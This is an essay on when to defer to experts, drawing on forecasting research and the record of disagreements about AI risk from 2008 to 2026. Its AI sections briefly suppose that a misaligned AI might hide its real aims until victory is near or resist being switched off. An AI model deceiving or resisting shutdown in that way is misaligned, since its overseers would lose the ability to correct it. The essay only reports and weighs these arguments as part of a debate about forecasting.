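Defenders of modesty can explain their opponents' beliefs in the same way. Someone who rejects the consensus may enjoy feeling braver or cleverer than the experts, and may find friends who admire them for it. Yudkowsky complains that people often accuse others of overconfidence but hardly ever of underconfidence, though underconfidence is just as much a mistake. The imbalance is reversed in his own circle, where he warns against underconfidence nine times as often as he warns against overconfidence.

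Money and friendship can add to these rewards. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai discusses problems advanced AI might cause, such as extreme concentration of power, that may be impossible to solve in time. He worries that a movement to solve them would attract people whose identities, livelihoods and social status depended on having good solutions. Such people would find it hard to admit that their solutions didn't work. A contrarian movement could therefore become overconfident even if most of its members had joined for good reasons.

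It could also become deferential, as Lewis thought the rationalists had. He thought they overestimated the gap between their leaders and outside experts, and underestimated the gap between an intelligent amateur in the community and someone able to advance a difficult field.

Yudkowsky has encountered this deference himself. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. A reader later mentioned having written a private list of disagreements with it. Yudkowsky asked why the reader's list had been private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, had done so publicly. Someone replied that he had a blind spot about his own position as a leader of the community. Another commenter had told him that remarks that would seem only mildly sarcastic from anyone else could feel like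 threats from him.

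## What studies of forecasting and advice show

Both sides can attribute their opponents' beliefs to fear or vanity, but that doesn't show who is right more often. Psychologists have tested this more directly by letting people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's, then comparing the original and revised estimates with the true answer.

### Taking advice from a stranger

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people consistently gave advice less weight than their own opinion. Advisers also seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each student then saw another student's estimate, chosen at random, and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were as well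 informed as the people they advised, so moving about halfway toward the advice would have been sensible. The best weight for the advice was 44%, but the students gave it only 27%.

The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that giving it its proper weight would have cut the error by only another 3% to 6%. The students did favour their own opinions, but they got most of the benefit just by giving the advice some weight.

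The better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 20%, and the other half gave it 33%. Better-informed students had reason to give advice less weight, but the full difference is hard to justify, since their own estimates were off by 46 years on average and the advisers' by 50. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's. Lewis would answer that those reasons had already gone into the estimate.

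In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer made up the advice by shifting each person's own estimate up or down by a fixed number of years. People moved towards this advice too, but their accuracy hardly changed. Compromise helps only when the other opinion contains information about the answer.

An average weight of 27% can also be misleading. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend to choose one of the two estimates instead of combining them, and that most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. In one of their studies, people kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time and roughly averaged the two 17.5% of the time. If both people's errors are independent and unbiased, averaging improves on your own estimate unless the other person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times yours.

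*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports that many people don't expect averaging to help. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about a committee whose five members misjudged the attendance at films by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. Sixty-seven of the adults thought the average of the five forecasts would be off by 30, which would be true only if all five members always erred in the same direction.

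People do worse still with several advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that they give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight. If everyone is equally accurate and independent, your own estimate should get a third of the weight with two advisers but only a ninth with eight. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports that people also heavily discount the opinions furthest from their own. This protects them from others' wild guesses, but it also keeps advice from correcting their own. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants used advice more than German ones did, but both groups used too little.

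Agreement among advisers can also mislead people. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue that people trust opinions that agree even when the opinions aren't independent, and so can become more confident in less accurate judgments. The five Verizon employees George dealt with were all reading from one system, and their agreement could have had this effect on a less stubborn customer.

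These experiments support averaging the estimates of people who know about equally little and give no reasons. They don't test someone who has studied a question for months and heard the arguments on both sides.

### Finding the better judges

In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey. In the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Mannes and colleagues use this case to introduce the idea of averaging the forecasts of a few people with good records, as a compromise between following one expert and averaging everyone.

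They tested it on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table gives the reduction in error compared with the average judge. The small groups had two to ten members.

| Whose estimate to use | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The best judge in the latest round | 12% | 15% |
| The judge with the best long-term record | 25% | 10% |
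| The average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| A small group chosen on the latest round | 34% | 26% |
| A small group chosen on long-term records | 42% | 24% |

Small groups clearly beat the single best judge, and did about as well as the whole crowd or somewhat better. Later work with larger samples supports this. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analysed forecasts of almost 200 events by 1,233 people, and found that the combined forecast improved when weight was given to people who had consistently improved the crowd's forecasts. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports similar success in picking good fantasy football players in advance.

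People often follow one expert when averaging several would serve them better. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students predict an interest rate in 24 rounds by relying on a panel of eleven economists. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all eleven chose one economist 80% of the time. Always taking the average would have beaten eight of the eleven economists, and only 16 of the 80 students beat that strategy. The result counts against deferring to a single impressive thinker, which Lewis thinks rationalists do too much.

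### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already given reason to doubt individual experts. He collected 28,000 predictions about politics from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003, and according to Leong (2017), the experts rarely did better than chance. They did hardly any better on their own specialities than on other subjects.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran forecasting tournaments between five university teams from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about some 500 events, including Russia's 2012 presidential election. The tournaments used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

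Each year the project picked the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they remained highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If their success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own beliefs. Frequent updating was the behaviour that best predicted accuracy. Rounding superforecasters' credences to the nearest 10% made the forecasts less accurate, so the difference between 60% and 65% was informative.

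Accuracy depended on training and teamwork as well as skill. Mellers (2014) describes experiments in which the project randomly assigned volunteers to test the effects of training, teamwork and grouping by ability. Training in probability included advice to consider several reference classes before the details of a case. Volunteers in teams did better than those working alone in all four years.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of crowds, scoring four groups from the project's last season on the same 136 questions. Two groups traded in a prediction market, where a contract's price served as the forecast. The other two worked in teams and stated probabilities, which an algorithm combined.

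| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team forecasts | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The superforecasters' crowds were about 21% more accurate than the ordinary teams' crowds, although they were less than a third the size. Even a simple average of the superforecaster teams' forecasts beat the best algorithm applied to the ordinary teams' forecasts by 15%. *Wanted*, a post on Overcoming Bias about a rival team in the tournament, likewise reports that a few dozen of the team's thousands of participants supplied most of the value.

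After the algorithm's adjustments, the two sets of team forecasts were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters were better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Correcting an ordinary crowd's overconfidence or underconfidence would therefore not have made its forecasts as good as the superforecasters'.

Atanasov and colleagues also cite a finding that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. This is the most famous claim about the project, and people often overstate it. In a 2022 review, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out that the project had combined its forecasts with its best algorithm, while the analysts had used an internal prediction market with little trading. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, which is still impressive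 for amateurs without classified information.

### Making an average more extreme

The project's algorithm also "extremized" the average forecast, moving it away from 0.5. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives two reasons this helps. Probabilities can't go above 1, so someone who ought to say 0.95 can err much further down than up, and such errors pull the average towards the middle. Forecasters also hedge because each knows only part of the evidence. The group as a whole knows more, which justifies a more confident forecast than the average of its members' forecasts.

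If the average is p, the extremized forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. The project used 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns 0.7 into 0.78, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which turns it into 0.75. Two peers who start from even odds and have completely separate evidence should use 2, which gives 0.84, the same as multiplying their odds. Satopää (2014) explains that the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Superforecasters shared information within their teams, which may be why they needed a smaller adjustment.

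### Both sides claim the tournament

In 2017, readers of Yudkowsky's chapter on Rule M argued about what these results meant. One suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament, because careful combinations of many forecasts beat almost every individual, and the few who beat the combination were usually lucky. Another answered that superforecasters were evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since they judge better than other people and can know it. The first reader replied that no version of modesty treats everyone's judgment as equally good, and that superforecasters should mostly ignore ordinary forecasters but still learn from one another.

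The tournament refutes Rule M, because someone with a superforecaster's record would be foolish to ignore that record, but it isn't evidence against Lewis's view, which gives more weight to people with better records. Even a superforecaster would usually do better to adopt the elite group's combined forecast. The group's members have different information and make partly different mistakes, and nobody can reliably pick next year's best forecaster.

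The project's estimate of 1.32 means that the superforecasters' average still needed some extremizing. Another reader, however, said that extremizing their predictions makes them worse, and took this as a sign that they weren't being modest. The first reader took it as a sign that they were, since people who take one another's separate evidence seriously will already have gone beyond the average, leaving nothing for an algorithm to add. The superforecasters may have needed a smaller correction because they learned from one another, or because they ignored weaker forecasters.

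A more useful suggestion in the same discussion was that the two sides differ over how to treat people who have no track record. Yudkowsky's supporters would give extra weight to those who reason well, while defenders of modesty doubt that this helps. The project's algorithm used both track records and signs of good reasoning. At its most extreme, it gave the forecaster with the best record about 16 times the weight of the median one, while test scores, time spent and frequent updating mattered less. Good habits of thought are therefore evidence of accuracy, as Yudkowsky says, but much weaker evidence than a track record.

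AI systems have since joined these contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. On its scale, where lower is better, always saying 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. That model was already ahead of the general public. The institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, but possibly as early as December 2025 or as late as January 2028. Another AI system came eighth in a forecasting competition on the website Metaculus in the summer of 2025, ahead of most of the people who entered.

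### Spotting studies that won't replicate

Forecasting tournaments compare people with one another, but they seldom test whether outsiders can recognise bad expert work. Replication projects come closer to testing this. Researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants, usually many more than in the original, to see whether the result appears again, and other people predict beforehand which results will hold up.

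Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Only about half of the 103 published findings replicated, and prediction markets forecast 75 of the 103 outcomes correctly. The project with the most prestigious sample tested 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the market forecast 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. Most of the traders were researchers, so these markets mainly show that a field can publish weak results even when its researchers can tell which ones are weak. Yudkowsky's model of institutions predicts this, because a researcher gains little by saying publicly that a colleague's finding is false.

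Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 studies and asked them to predict whether each would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also saw a description of the strength of the original evidence. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

An outsider can therefore sometimes do better than trusting a journal. But 59% is a small advantage, and the outsiders only had to doubt a claim, which is much easier than finding a better one. They also improved when they learned about the evidence, which is some support for examining the evidence instead of only asking who published the result.

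### COVID-19 and masks

Rationalists often cite early 2020 as a time when they saw what officials missed. On January 27, Matthew Barnett warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that the new coronavirus might cause a severe global pandemic. Over the following weeks, US health officials kept telling the public that the immediate risk to Americans was low. At the end of February, the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged readers to prepare in a post titled *Seeing the Smoke*. He compared the public to people in an experiment who sat in a room filling with smoke because nobody else was reacting.

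But the officials didn't all agree. On February 25, a few days before Falkovich's essay, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and might cause severe disruption. Readers who took Falkovich's advice were siding with one senior official against others who sounded calmer.

The dispute over masks was sharper. On February 29 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public and health workers needed them. Scott Alexander reviewed the research on March 23 and concluded that masks probably gave some protection, but that people should leave scarce supplies to hospitals. He said that if the shortage ended, people should follow the Chinese, Hong Kong and Japanese guidelines, which suggested masks in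 crowded places. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings on April 3, and the World Health Organization followed in June.

Alexander was right that the flat denial went beyond the evidence, and he said so before the CDC changed its advice. He was also following other health authorities, much as Yudkowsky had followed economists on Japan. Later trials suggest that the benefit of masks was modest. In a Danish trial, 1.8% of people advised to wear surgical masks became infected, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed infections with symptoms by about 9%.

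The rationalists made mistakes as well. In a LessWrong thread of practical advice from late February, people recommended covering door handles and other surfaces with copper tape to kill the virus. The CDC later estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contacts with a contaminated surface caused an infection. In December 2020 Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly reviews of the pandemic many rationalists relied on, expected a more contagious variant to cause a huge new wave in the United States by spring. Cases rose in April, but to less than a third of the winter peak.

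Superforecasters did badly on one important question. In his April 2020 essay *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*, Alexander notes that on February 20 they gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later, and the count did pass 200,000. One miss isn't enough to discredit them. Alexander's larger point was that nobody needed to be sure of a pandemic to prepare for one, so Falkovich's readers could have been right to stock up even if they were no better at forecasting than anyone else.

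These examples have the same weakness as the ones in Yudkowsky's book, because people chose them after learning what happened. Someone who warns about each of ten outbreaks will be right about the one that becomes a pandemic, and people will keep quoting that warning.

### Feedback, scores and choosing questions

Wei Dai's success in early 2020 was easier to measure than most, because he bet in February that American shares would fall and made a large profit when they did. But a single win is weak evidence of skill, even when it is large. One big bet can decide a trader's earnings for the year, and Atanasov and colleagues found that traders' rankings were less stable from season to season than those of people who stated probabilities on many questions.

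The superforecasters had advantages that people arguing with experts rarely have. Half of their questions closed within 82 days, so they soon learned whether they had been wrong and could change how they worked. Somebody else wrote the questions and kept the scores, so the forecasters couldn't forget their failures.

Forecasters could also choose where to disagree. If they skipped a question, the project gave them the average score of the people who had answered it, so they lost nothing by avoiding subjects they didn't understand. Choosing well can matter more than general ability. Suppose a crowd scores 0.20 on each of a hundred questions, and a forecaster who knows a lot about ten of them scores 0.10 on those and 0.30 on the rest. If she uses her own judgment on every question, she averages 0.28, much worse than the crowd. If she uses it only on her ten and copies the crowd on the other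 ninety, she averages 0.19 and beats the crowd. But if she can't tell which ten she knows well and picks ten at random, she can expect about 0.21, slightly worse than if she had copied the crowd on every question.

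## Disagreeing with experts about AI risk, 2008 to 2026

Superforecasters usually learned within months whether they were right, but people who disagreed with AI researchers in 2008 had to wait much longer, and some of those questions are still unresolved. Yudkowsky's admirers say that he was right about AI before the experts were, while his critics point to predictions that failed. Both can find support because he made several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. For example, someone can believe that human-level AI is coming and will be hard to control without believing that it will arrive suddenly or will probably kill everyone.

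| Claim | What experts thought at the time | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI could come within decades | Most doubted it in 2006, but by 2013 many thought it likely by about 2050 | Most experts accept it |
| Making such an AI safe is a real technical problem | Hardly any academics worked on it | Most experts accept it, and nobody has solved it |
| Progress will be sudden, and a small team could cause it | Few had studied the question, and Hanson argued against it | Wrong so far about small teams, still open about speed |
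| Catastrophe is very likely | Many saw some risk, but few thought it very likely | Most experts still put the risk far below Yudkowsky's figure |

### When human-level AI might arrive

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of poll respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that it would take more than fifty years. Opinion looked different a few years later. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe their 2012 and 2013 survey of four groups of experts. The median respondent saw an even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by a date between 2040 and 2050. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general intelligence, and probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers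 did. But the highly cited AI researchers who replied also gave a median of 2050.

The largest surveys since then come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The combined forecast in 2022 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast from 2,778 researchers put that date at 2047.

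These dates are less precise than they look. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the answer was 2116 instead of 2047. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast, so anyone who wants to defer to them has to choose between the two answers.

The newest evidence comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an affordable system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all useful non-physical work. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that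 most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

Panellists agreeing that AGI exists isn't quite the same as AGI existing. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) complained that the institute had presented a similar forecast as the probability of rapid progress, when it was a forecast of how many panellists would say progress had been rapid. The institute corrected its wording.

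The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best result at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

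Yudkowsky was therefore right to take human-level AI seriously when most people at the 2006 conference did not. But he was in the minority for only a few years, and his own early predicted dates for it were much too soon.

### Whether useful work was possible

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that academics' neglect of alignment before 2015 meant that no useful work was possible. How strongly this neglect counts as evidence depends on how likely academics were to take up the problem if they could make progress on it. Suppose someone is initially 50% confident that useful work was possible. If academics would have had a 90% chance of producing some by 2015, assuming it was possible, its absence should lower that confidence to about 9%. If the chance was only 20%, confidence should fall to about 44%.

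Yudkowsky thought their chance was low because a long, risky project is a poor way to compete for publications. MIRI's donors allowed its staff to ignore that competition. When he explained this to people working on existential risk in Europe, he felt they heard him claiming that MIRI was more impressive than academia. He had meant only that MIRI had different incentives, and he points out that academics themselves complain about the pressure to publish.

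His explanation of the silence was good. After 2015, as money and interest arrived, universities and AI companies began producing a lot of alignment research. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by having people choose the better of two behaviours. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots. But much of this research needed capable neural networks to experiment on, which nobody had in 2008, so academics who thought it was too early for that kind of work were partly right.

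Whether MIRI used its freedom well is a separate question. Its best-known technical result is "logical induction", published in 2016, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. That year Open Philanthropy, a large funder, sent several MIRI papers to reviewers, who were not very impressed, and gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had praised the logical induction paper.

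MIRI started a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of it secret. In 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. By 2024 its priority was persuading governments and the public to stop the development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. MIRI's record supports Yudkowsky's view that academia was neglecting a real problem, but gives little support to the idea that an institute with better incentives could solve it. MIRI was more successful at persuading other people to work on alignment.

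More AI researchers have come to think that AI risk deserves greater attention. The share of respondents to the AI Impacts survey who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky and Hanson began their public debate about the speed of AI progress in 2008, and MIRI published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights, working on "a brain in a box in a basement". Their AI would become able to rewrite its own code, and each improvement would help it find the next.

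He supported this with several facts about human intelligence. A person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees, although their brains have much the same design, so a small change in design can apparently make an enormous difference. And evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind. Hanson thought intelligence depends more on accumulating a great deal of useful knowledge. He expected many groups to improve their systems at once and trade what they learned, so no single group would get far ahead.

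Looking back at the debate in 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel thought these facts were weak support for such an extreme forecast (*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*). The size of the genome may show that a short program could in principle learn everything a person can, but running it might take an enormous amount of computing power, which a small team with the right insight would still have to obtain.

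AI has developed more as Hanson described. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on computers and data, and release improved models that their competitors soon match. Econlib (2016) had already judged Hanson the winner, though it agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI might hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of victory. Hanson made mistakes too. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and Garfinkel calls it a clear dead end.

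Yudkowsky expected sudden progress to begin once AI systems could do most AI research themselves, so steady progress before that point is only weak evidence against him. The failure of the basement story also doesn't show how fast progress will be after that point. His theory would have been easier to test if he had said more about what to expect before then.

### How likely a catastrophe is

In Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey, experts on average put the chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity at about one in three, including an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

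In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After this, nobody could credibly say that all serious experts dismissed the danger. But the statement gave no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could reasonably have signed it.

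The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more precise figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so the experts' figures for extinction should be lower.

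People who work on existential risk are more worried. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in that field estimated the probability that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. The median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it.

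Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022 he was writing as though it was practically certain. That level of confidence is far above the median estimate of every group described here, including the one most likely to sympathise with him. Experts have moved much closer to his view that the danger is real, but not to his estimate of how likely it is.

### Who counts as an expert

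Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that most AI researchers have never studied the arguments for catastrophe, so their doubts shouldn't count for much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested part of this claim by surveying 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. One question was about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. This is a basic step in the argument that a misaligned AI would resist control. Only 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

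People who knew the ideas also tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern even if reading never changed anyone's mind. Field had participants read either a short argument for AI risk or a short, ordinary news article, then asked for their opinions again.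 Answers hardly changed in either group. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of a long argument, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

Choosing a better group of experts is also hard. Counting only the people who know instrumental convergence well leaves about 23 of the 111. Much of that smaller group may be safety researchers, who made up around ten of the full sample and whom Field had mostly recruited through a fellowship in the subject. Lewis discounted philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but the same objection applies to them, because many chose the work after finding the arguments convincing.

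Machine learning researchers know more about how current systems behave, and in Field's survey the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Superforecasters have the best records on short-term political questions. All of this expertise is relevant to judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but nobody has a track record on that question.

### Forecasts that time has settled

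In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was designed to get these groups to learn from one another. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views very much.

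A smaller project later chose 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. After they had worked together to find the reasons, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The gap could not have stayed so large if everyone had followed Lewis's advice and treated the others as peers, so each group must have thought the other was worse at judging this question.

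By 2025 the tournament's organisers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. On four questions about how well AI would do on particular tests, the results that occurred had been given an average probability of 9.7% by superforecasters and 24.6% by specialists. Both groups had expected much slower progress, especially the superforecasters.

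This is a reason to trust the specialists more about AI, but over all the settled questions, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Specialists were too optimistic about climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect more from the technology they study, which happened to be correct about AI. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so we can't tell from the results whose long-term fears are reasonable.

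One of the four AI questions was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which about 8% of contestants win a gold medal. Yudkowsky had also made a forecast about AI performance in this contest. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano looked for a question on which their theories of AI progress gave different predictions. Christiano expected AI to change the economy gradually and visibly before it became powerful enough to be catastrophic, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. They had trouble finding a clear disagreement that could be settled before a catastrophe. They eventually compared the probabilities they gave to an AI reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano recorded them in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

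Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Only Google had officially entered and had its results certified, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems, Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Luong and Lockhart announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The table gives the squared-error score for each forecast. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The tournament and the bet had slightly different conditions.

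| Forecaster | Credence in a gold medal by 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky did best, but he also thought that an AI winning gold was unlikely. Since his credence was twice Christiano's, the outcome is one bit of evidence in his favour. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano had first suggested that observers who trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won. He then moved this suggestion to a footnote and added that a much smaller change would be reasonable, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

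The bet wasn't a clear case of an outsider against the experts either. One reader thought most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have put the odds above 16%, while Christiano guessed most academics in AI would agree with him. Even people close to the work could be far too cautious in their forecasts. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, predicted in 2021 that the best AI would score 30% on a much easier set of problems by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

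The medal was also weak evidence about how suddenly AI improves. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond anything an AI had done. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his credence in a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. That seems too large a change for a result that depended so much on which problems came up.

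### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel's 2022 post was mainly about deference to prominent figures like Yudkowsky, which is different from the kind of deference Yudkowsky attacks. Yudkowsky had just published an essay suggesting that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel had the impression that a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. He thought too much deference might be part of the reason. Garfinkel considered the danger serious, with a low to middle single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. But he thought Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

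He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, including two predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also began a programming language called Flare and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

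Yudkowsky's predictions in the debate with Hanson were a third example. The other examples depend more on one's view of the arguments. Garfinkel thought that the case for AI risk in the early 2010s had gaps too large to support a credence of 50%. He also criticised Yudkowsky for relying on "coherence arguments", which hold that a capable AI will act as if it is maximising a single quantity, because otherwise it would make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had objected that almost any behaviour can count as maximising something, so these arguments are of very little use for prediction. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

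Garfinkel said that his own examples were cherry-picked and that a full list would make Yudkowsky look better. Like the successes in *Inadequate Equilibria*, the examples therefore can't establish a success rate. They can still show that a claim of exceptional foresight is wrong, and Yudkowsky's early predictions closely resemble his current one. In each case, he was confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone unless a few people acted.

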